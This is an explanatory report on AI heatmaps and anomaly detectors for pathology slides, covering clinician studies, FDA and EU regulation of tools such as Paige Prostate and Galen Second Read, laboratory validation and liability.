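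A heatmap's position can still help indicate whether a diagnosis is right. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* tested four AI algorithms on colonoscopy images, and all four were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. A heatmap that misses the polyp is therefore a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but good coverage is a weaker reason to trust it, since an algorithm can find a polyp and still misclassify it.

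### Using heatmaps to find shortcuts

Heatmaps may be more useful to developers than to pathologists, because they can expose a model whose correct answers depend on irrelevant features. Hägele and colleagues tested this by planting flaws in their training data. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise cancer in 200 × 200 pixel patches, after replacing a 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner of every cancer patch with a single colour similar to the stain. The network scored 100% on the test patches, but the heatmap for a single patch was enough to show that it relied on the corner.

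The square covered about 0.06% of the patch and was sometimes barely visible. An anomaly map would not have revealed it, because such a map gives the whole patch one score. Developers who want to check an anomaly detector for such shortcuts therefore also need a finer map, even if pathologists never see it.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained a network on patches whose labels depended only on the cell in the centre. The relevance maps showed that the network focused on the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere in a patch. They also trained a melanoma classifier without any examples of necrosis (dead tissue), which is common on tumour slides. The map showed that the classifier mistook large areas of necrosis for cancer. Developers could use such maps to decide what to add to the training data, without first labelling a large new test set.

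These examples favoured heatmaps because the researchers knew what they had planted. A real shortcut might be a slight difference in stain, which affects every pixel, so the map has no suspicious spot to highlight. Some highlighted features are also hard to judge. The melanoma maps gave weak positive relevance to lymphocytes that had moved into the tumour. These cells often accompany cancer but also occur without it, so a model that relies on them will sometimes be wrong. Someone who didn't know this could easily accept the map as sensible.

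### What pathologists say they want

King, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, interviewed 20 pathologists and five trainees at five NHS organisations in the north of England and asked them what they thought of AI being a "black box", whose reasoning users can't see. Most did not mind, as long as a proper evaluation had shown the tool to be accurate and useful. Several said that pathologists are black boxes too, since experienced ones may recognise a disease at once but struggle to explain how. Some worried that requiring explanations could limit what AI can do.

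The researchers had expected a different result. Their earlier review of 101 documents, *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that trust was essential for pathologists to adopt AI, and the literature suggested that explanations could provide it. After the interviews, they no longer considered explanations a requirement. They contrast this with a survey in which radiologists wanted algorithms to be understandable. One possible reason for the difference is that other doctors often look at X-rays themselves but rarely question a pathologist's reading of a slide.

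Interviewees generally supported tools that highlight regions of interest, but had reservations about how pathologists would use them. One feared concentrating on the highlighted parts "to the detriment of maybe not looking at all the rest". Some therefore preferred to use the software for a second read. Many wanted to use the AI only on request, such as for a difficult case, although most would accept automatic use in some situations. They also expected highlighting to help more in prostate biopsies than in breast or kidney tissue, where lesions usually have clearer borders.

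The interviewees had never used AI, so they were predicting their own behaviour. Only four of the 20 pathologists reported cases on screen. All five organisations belonged to a partnership that develops AI for pathology, which may have made their staff more favourable to it than pathologists elsewhere.

If pathologists judge tools mainly by their accuracy, anomaly detectors are at a disadvantage. A developer can test a classifier for common cancers on thousands of slides, but may have only one or two slides of a rare disease to test an anomaly detector on. A heatmap at least lets the pathologist check each flag by highlighting the tissue.

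In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans and Retzlaff (2022) used quantitative and qualitative methods to study how users responded to samples of current explanation techniques for digital pathology. They concluded that developers face dilemmas in designing explanations that are safe and effective. Users' preferences alone don't show whether an explanation is either. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe a study of 27 eye doctors who often believed they understood an AI output better than they did.

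### Circles on request

A heatmap also covers the tissue that the pathologist needs to see. The American company PathologyWatch removed heatmaps from its skin biopsy software, a supervised classifier, on the advice of dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin disease. Requa, Godard and colleagues (2022) say in *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* that the software instead circles each region it used for its diagnosis, which leaves more of the slide visible. The result stays hidden until the pathologist opens the AI menu.

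This design fits the preference for AI on demand and lets the pathologist form an opinion first. As described, however, it doesn't ensure a second read, because the pathologist can open the menu before making a diagnosis. Requa and colleagues evaluated the software's accuracy but did not compare how pathologists performed with circles versus heatmaps.

Circles also discard information. To select regions, the developers counted a patch as positive only if its score exceeded 0.8. A patch scoring 0.79 would therefore be excluded, although on a heatmap it would have almost the same colour as one scoring just above 0.8. Circles suit a compact tumour better than single cancer cells scattered through the stomach wall, which could require either dozens of small circles or one too large to help much. For an anomaly detector, a thin outline with adjustable thresholds might work better, and the pathologist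 could switch to the full map when needed.

### Do heatmaps improve diagnosis?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations for medical images. Most involved X-rays or MRI, and 37 tested heatmaps or similar displays. The median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. Across all types of explanation, trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly.

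The better experiments, all from outside pathology, give less reason for optimism about heatmaps:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decision changes that explanations prompted were wrong.
- Forty-five emergency doctors used AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays during routine work. The software was accurate, but they did not change their diagnoses.
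- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding maps of the tumour's location to simpler AI output reduced accuracy.

Some smaller studies found improvements, and diagnosis reportedly improved significantly in one clinical deployment at three centres. The setting and the display's design probably matter a lot.

A heatmap could still be useful if it helped doctors notice when the AI was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so poor heatmap software does not explain the result. Only six of the 51 reviewed studies directly tested whether explanations protect against AI errors. Two of the six found a benefit, and both used special designs. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed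 similar cases.

An anomaly detector that uses the distance method could fairly easily show similar cases beside a red patch, because it already finds the stored patches closest to each new one. A pathologist could then see that the nearest ordinary tissue was, say, inflamed stomach lining, and judge whether the difference looked like disease or a staining fault. This suggestion is based only on an analogy with radiology and would need testing with pathologists.

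### Two radiographer experiments

Most studies show the heatmap together with the AI's diagnosis, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* avoided this by showing the heatmap first. The 94 participants, who were student and qualified radiographers, looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. On abnormal cases, their accuracy changed as follows:

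| Group | No AI | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

The drop after the heatmap was statistically significant when the researchers analysed both groups together. One explanation is that the participants saw which areas had influenced the AI's diagnosis before they knew the diagnosis itself, so they couldn't tell whether a bright area was evidence of a fracture or of healthy bone. An anomaly map avoids this ambiguity because its colour always means "unusual".

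The test conditions were harsh, since the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations and many participants viewed the images on their phones. The experiment shows that a heatmap from a poor model can make readers perform worse, but not how a good anomaly map would affect pathologists.

Some of the same researchers examined trust more closely in a smaller experiment, *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), with 12 radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. When the radiographers saw an abnormality, they disagreed completely with the heatmap's location 45.8% of the time and agreed completely only 22.2%. Yet their consensus matched the AI's diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations.

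Their trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heatmap (0.58) than with agreement with the diagnosis (0.37). But trust had little to do with whether they would change their decision. They said the AI would change it in only two of 216 responses, and that it might in another 35. These figures reflect what the experts said they would do, so they may understate the AI's influence in practice.

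Rainey and colleagues used the radiographers' own consensus as the correct diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the radiographers trusted the AI more when it was right or just when it agreed with them. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, another radiology study, found a similar pattern in interviews. Image explanations raised confidence when they matched what the radiologist saw and lowered it when they exposed AI errors. The drop in confidence is useful, but the rise could lead to false confirmation.

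### Where pathologists look

No known experiment has compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without a heatmap, whether an anomaly map or any other kind, while keeping the rest of the display the same. The closest pathology studies change several things at once. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports 3,824 readings by pathologists, with and without a supervised tool, in rounds at least four weeks apart. The pathologists were faster, more confident and more accurate with the tool, but it showed a probability score as well as a heatmap.

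Pathologists who spend longer on the critical regions of a slide tend to be more accurate, according to *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns*. A heatmap that directs them to those regions could therefore help.

According to *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope*, eye-tracking in radiology separates search failures, in which the reader never looks at the lesion, from recognition failures, in which the reader looks at it but does not recognise it. Asking pathologists to view all the tissue before the heatmap appears might prevent search failures, but it would help less when a pathologist sees a few odd cells and dismisses them because the heatmap leaves them uncoloured.

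Eye-tracking has produced some evidence about AI explanations outside pathology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 close-up photographs of moles and melanomas. Explanations based on features that dermatologists use raised their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI alone. The dermatologists fixated on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests they were working harder. But Ud Din and colleagues cite another study in which doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Doctors may look harder only once they suspect an error, which would explain both results.

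The tools for a similar study in pathology exist. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025) provides a dataset of pathologists' eye movements, slide navigation and decisions, along with code that matches eye and mouse movements to positions on a slide as the viewer zooms and pans.

Researchers could test a heatmap by giving every pathologist the anomaly score for each slide but showing the heatmap for only half of the slides, chosen at random for each pathologist. The set would need three kinds of difficult slide: rare tumours that the heatmap colours, rare tumours that it misses, and ordinary biopsies in which it colours folds or other artefacts. An expert panel would settle the diagnoses beforehand. The researchers would then compare pathologists' diagnoses, requests for IHC and reading times with and without the heatmap, as well as the share of the tissue the heatmap leaves uncoloured that they examined at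 high magnification.

The slides with tumours that the detector missed would need the largest share of the effort. If 20 pathologists each read ten of these slides, half with the map, there would be 100 readings with it and 100 without. That would be roughly enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of tumours found, if the readings were independent. The researchers would probably need more slides, because readings of the same slide or by the same pathologist are related: some slides are harder than others, and some pathologists are better at finding tumours. Detecting a smaller fall would require a much larger study, perhaps shared between several hospitals, since few laboratories have enough rare tumours that their own detector misses.

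## What regulators require of software that assists pathologists

Before a company can sell software in the United States that points out suspicious tissue on slides, it must test pathologists with and without the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set this and other conditions in 2021, when it authorised Paige Prostate, the supervised classifier later used in Articulate Pro. By mid-2026, only one other product had joined the same class. Both are used to look for prostate cancer, and neither may replace a pathologist's reading. An anomaly detector would be harder to authorise because it is meant to catch diseases that nobody has listed in advance.

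### What the pathologist must still do

FDA authorised Paige Prostate for H&E-stained prostate needle biopsies, scanned on a particular Philips scanner and opened in Paige's own viewer. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces the agency's decision summary in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*. It prescribes this order of work:

1. The software analyses the scan in the background.
2. The pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which means that more information is needed.
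3. Only then does the pathologist switch on the output. If the software classified the slide as suspicious, a mark appears on the single most suspicious spot.
4. A pathologist who had not recognised cancer re-examines the slide, starting at the mark.
5. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis, ordering stains or asking colleagues as usual.

Pathologists therefore read an unmarked slide as fully as any other. The 2021 version did not grade cancers or show the tissue map that pathologists used in Articulate Pro.

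### The study behind the authorisation

Sixteen pathologists, 14 of them generalists, read 527 slides, each from a different patient and 171 of them with cancer. They read each slide unaided and then immediately again with the software's output. The analysis counted "defer" as a positive answer. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4), while specificity hardly changed.

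The published averages imply that, in 2,736 readings of cancer slides, pathologists who saw the software's output changed about 213 answers from negative to positive and 12 from positive to negative. About 169 of the 213 went from "no cancer" to "defer", which counted as positive. The software therefore mainly led pathologists to ask for more information, and an anomaly score could do the same without naming a disease.

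Some of the gain may have come from reading the slides twice, since no group did so without the software. Two pathologists contributed a large share of the gain. They had the lowest unaided sensitivity, about 74%, and gained 24.0 and 19.3 points. The other 14 gained 5.3 points on average.

FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%. A patient usually has 12 to 14 cores taken, often with cancer in several, so missing it in one core doesn't necessarily mean missing the disease. The study also barred the extra stains pathologists normally order when in doubt, and the researchers deliberately chose tiny tumours to make about half of the cancer slides difficult. When it announced the authorisation, FDA acknowledged that the study had not measured the effect on patients' final diagnoses, though an FDA official said finding more cancerous samples could ultimately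 save lives.

A smaller test checked whether the software's results stayed the same when slides were rescanned. The software labelled all 35 cancer slides correctly on all three scanners tested, but only 30 of the 36 benign slides were labelled correctly on all three. Even when one scanner was used for three scans, only 32 of the benign slides were labelled correctly every time. Some flags are therefore likely to appear or disappear when a laboratory rescans the same tissue.

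### The conditions for later products

FDA used its De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The decision created a device class, and later products with the same intended use can enter it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already there. They also have to meet the class's special controls, which are legally binding. According to eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, the online text of the regulation, developers must:

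- state on the label that the software supplements a complete standard evaluation of the slide;
- describe the situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality;
- train it on slides that reflect the range of preparation methods and difficult cases it will meet;
- measure how much its results vary between scanners, operators and sites;
- compare the intended users' performance with and without it, with enough cases in each relevant subgroup to calculate confidence intervals.

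Ibex obtained the second authorisation in January 2025 for Galen Second Read, also a supervised classifier. The software analyses prostate biopsies only after a pathologist has diagnosed the whole case as benign, then flags suspicious slides and shows a heatmap. According to the FDA's clearance document (2025), laboratories are not meant to use the output to rule out cancer or skip the standard assessment.

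Because Galen re-examines only benign diagnoses, it can raise sensitivity but not specificity. In a study with 12 pathologists, sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% and specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. The pathologists wrongly changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings and recovered 41 of the 113 cancers they had first called benign. They still missed the other 72, either because the software hadn't flagged them or because the pathologist dismissed the flag.

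Another study shows how false alarms add up over a case. Among biopsies first diagnosed as benign, Galen left 91.6% of truly benign slides unflagged but only 46.9% of truly benign cases, because one flagged slide is enough to flag a case. The totals in Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* work out to about 17 slides per case. A laboratory that ran an anomaly detector on cases with many slides would face the same problem.

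### Can any tool rule out slides in late 2026?

In mid-2026, Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* still listed only Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read in the class. Innolitics' wider count in *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) included seven algorithms for whole-slide images authorised by April. Four were older programs that score IHC stains, and the seventh, ArteraAI Prostate, helps predict outcomes for patients diagnosed with prostate cancer. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that a breast cancer version followed in 2026.

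The FDA's new clearances in August were for supporting software. *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes an AI-assisted program that checks image quality, and *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a slide viewer.

None of these products lets a US laboratory report a biopsy without a pathologist reading it. A rule-out tool would not qualify for the Paige class, because the label of every device in the class must include an instruction to evaluate the slide completely. Its developer would need a separate authorisation, such as the one AutoPap received for cervical smears.

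Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read are both used after a pathologist's first diagnosis, so neither is authorised for ordering the queue. A developer selling an anomaly detector for triage would therefore probably need a new authorisation, even though pathologists would still read every slide.

### The EU's device rules and AI Act

In the EU, software that helps diagnose disease from tissue samples falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Device Regulation (IVDR). Developers must complete a conformity assessment and attach a CE mark before selling it, as Yousef and colleagues explain. Cancer diagnostics belong to the second-highest of the regulation's four risk classes, so an independent body must check the evidence. The IVDR doesn't prohibit rule-out, but a developer would have to declare it as the intended purpose and show that it is safe.

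A hospital that trains its own detector may be able to use the IVDR's exemption for devices made and used within one institution. It would still need to have a quality management system and justify not using a product already on the market.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes medical devices that need an independent check. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to check every result.

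Awareness may offer limited protection, since some pathologists in the laryngeal experiment followed a wrong diagnosis despite a low-confidence warning.

The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will apply to biopsy tools from 2 August 2028, the date for AI in products, such as medical devices, that EU safety laws already cover. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for uses listed in the Act, but the only triage on that list is of emergency patients. The IVDR already applies.

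### Testing a detector for diseases nobody has listed

The US special controls don't require software to target a single named disease, but they do require test samples that represent the "entire spectrum of challenging cases likely to be encountered". Developers of a prostate cancer detector can list most of these cases, such as tiny tumours, shrunken glands and tissue changed by treatment. For an anomaly detector, the cases include diseases that its developers have never considered.

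The IVDR requires developers to demonstrate scientific validity, meaning a link between what a test measures and a clinical condition or bodily state. An anomaly score measures how much a sample differs from ordinary tissue, but harmless tissue can also score high, so the developer would have to show that this difference is a useful sign of disease in general.

Slides are also scarce for many rare diseases. The table shows how little we can conclude about a disease from a perfect result on few examples.

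| Slides of the disease, all flagged | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% |

A developer could instead claim a certain sensitivity for broad groups of diseases, such as all rare cancers of the stomach. To test whether the claim holds for unlisted diseases, an independent laboratory could choose diseases that were not used in development, after the developer had fixed the software and its threshold.

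The analysis should then treat each disease as one observation, because slides of the same disease tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the laboratory chooses 40 diseases with five slides each, and the detector flags every slide of 36 diseases and none of the other four, for a sensitivity of 90%. Treating the 200 slides as independent would give a confidence interval of 85% to 94%, but counting 40 diseases gives 76% to 97%. The wider interval is a better guide to how the detector would handle a new disease, provided the 40 are typical of what laboratories will see.

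A test of pathologists using such a tool could follow the study of Paige Prostate. Pathologists would choose between "report as an ordinary finding" and "investigate further", first without the anomaly score and then with it. Ordering IHC on a melanoma would count as correct even if the pathologist could not name the tumour from the H&E slide, and unnecessary investigations of ordinary slides would count against the tool. The label could list known weaknesses, such as collagenous colitis and very small tumours.

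The closest US precedent for an anomaly detector is Paige PanCancer Detect, a tool for finding common cancers and rare variants in many organs. *Paige's cancer detection AI gets FDA breakthrough status* (pharmaphorum) reports that the tool received this designation, which gives developers closer contact with the FDA and faster review but does not authorise sale. The tool's target is broad but limited to cancer, whereas an anomaly detector is also supposed to find unusual infections and inflammation.

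An anomaly detector whose heatmap is meant to draw attention to melanoma would not fit FDA's quality control category, which covers AI that finds artefacts on slide images. Output from devices in that category is not intended for diagnosis.

### Trying the tool without showing its output

Authorised software can still fail in a particular laboratory. *Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance* (Zerbe, Schwen et al., 2024) describes a project in which laboratories in Europe and Asia tried AI apps, some authorised and some not. One app gave clearly inadequate results in several laboratories. Another did so in only one, possibly because it was incompatible with scans from a specific scanner. These reports were informal feedback from users, so they don't show how common such failures are.

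Yousef and colleagues recommend introducing a tool in stages. Much of this is advice, but some related duties are law.

| Measure | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Compare readers with and without the software | Legal duty for US developers in the Paige class |
| Report serious harm linked to the device | Legal duty for developers in the US and EU |
| Verify an authorised test's basic performance before use | Legal duty for US laboratories |
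| Assign trained people to oversee high-risk AI | Legal duty for EU users from August 2028 |
| Validate fully on the laboratory's own mix of cases | Advice |
| Run the tool silently first | Advice |
| Write a policy for disagreements | Advice |
| Set warning and stop thresholds | Advice |
| Name a clinical and a technical owner | Advice |

Local validation starts with slides that the laboratory has already reported. These should cover its usual stains, scanners and patient groups, and include cases likely to make the software fail. Next comes a silent run, in which the software analyses new biopsies alongside normal reporting but pathologists don't see the results. The laboratory can then measure accuracy, speed and technical failures without affecting care. For an anomaly detector, it could also count how often folds and tears on ordinary slides cause false alarms, which the Berlin study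 did not measure. A silent run can't show whether the tool would improve diagnoses or save time, because nobody has used the output. That requires a controlled trial with pathologists, which is the next step in the sequence Yousef and colleagues set out.

A silent run also raises an ethical problem if the software gives a high score to a biopsy that a pathologist has just reported as gastritis. Another pathologist should review such cases promptly so that any missed cancer can still be treated. The Welsh evaluation found its missed carcinoma through a similar comparison. The reviewers should also check a random sample of low-scoring biopsies for cancers that both the software and the first pathologist missed.

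### When the score and the diagnosis disagree

A pathologist can easily see when the output of a classifier such as Paige Prostate contradicts the diagnosis. But a high anomaly score can be consistent with a correct diagnosis of gastritis, because the score may come from a fold in the tissue or a second disease nearby.

A laboratory's policy could ask the pathologist to examine the highest-scoring tissue and record what explains the score. If the pathologist finds no explanation, a colleague would review the case, or the laboratory would do deeper cuts or immunohistochemistry. The policy should also say that a low score is never a reason to cancel a planned test.

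### After a new scanner or stain

Yousef and colleagues advise laboratories to assess the effect of any change in scanner, stain or software, and to revalidate the tool if necessary. They also recommend deciding beforehand which results would trigger an investigation or a shutdown, and keeping a way to return to the previous version. They cite a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. Those pairs came from many fields, so the figure is not an estimate for pathology software.

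Using a new scanner can also take a laboratory outside the authorisation of its AI tool. Proscia's clearance includes a change plan, agreed with FDA in advance, that lets the company validate its viewer with additional authorised scanners without a new submission. The plan covers only the viewer, so an AI tool authorised for one scanner is still authorised only for that scanner. Yousef and colleagues say the laboratory is responsible for checking that an authorisation covers its actual workflow.

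A laboratory using an anomaly detector could keep a fixed set of ordinary and anomalous slides and rescan them after every change. It would then compare the scores and count the slides whose scores cross the threshold.

The daily share of flagged slides gives a quicker warning because it doesn't depend on final diagnoses. Suppose a laboratory scores 100 slides a day and normally flags 20. If the slides are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so more than 32 flags or fewer than 8 would be very unusual. Slides from the same patient tend to score alike, so the real limits should be wider. Pathologists will soon complain about too many flags, but they may not notice too few, which is the more dangerous change.

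### Who answers for an error?

Under FDA's terms for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, the pathologist makes the final diagnosis. According to the decision summary for Galen, the laboratory must ensure that the images are good enough. The developer must maintain a quality system, label the product truthfully and report serious harm. These rules don't settle who pays compensation when a patient is harmed, which is largely a matter for US state courts.

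New EU product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by defective software will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. A claim against the hospital or pathologist would still depend on national law.

Suppose a pathologist reports a stomach melanoma as gastritis after seeing a low anomaly score. If the label warned that the tool can miss small tumours and required a full reading, the maker would have a stronger defence, and attention would turn to how the pathologist read the slide. If the laboratory had ignored the label and used the score to skip that reading, it would probably bear much more of the responsibility. Naming an owner for the tool, as Yousef and colleagues advise, doesn't transfer anyone's legal liability, but it gives someone the job of stopping the tool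 when its scores start to drift.
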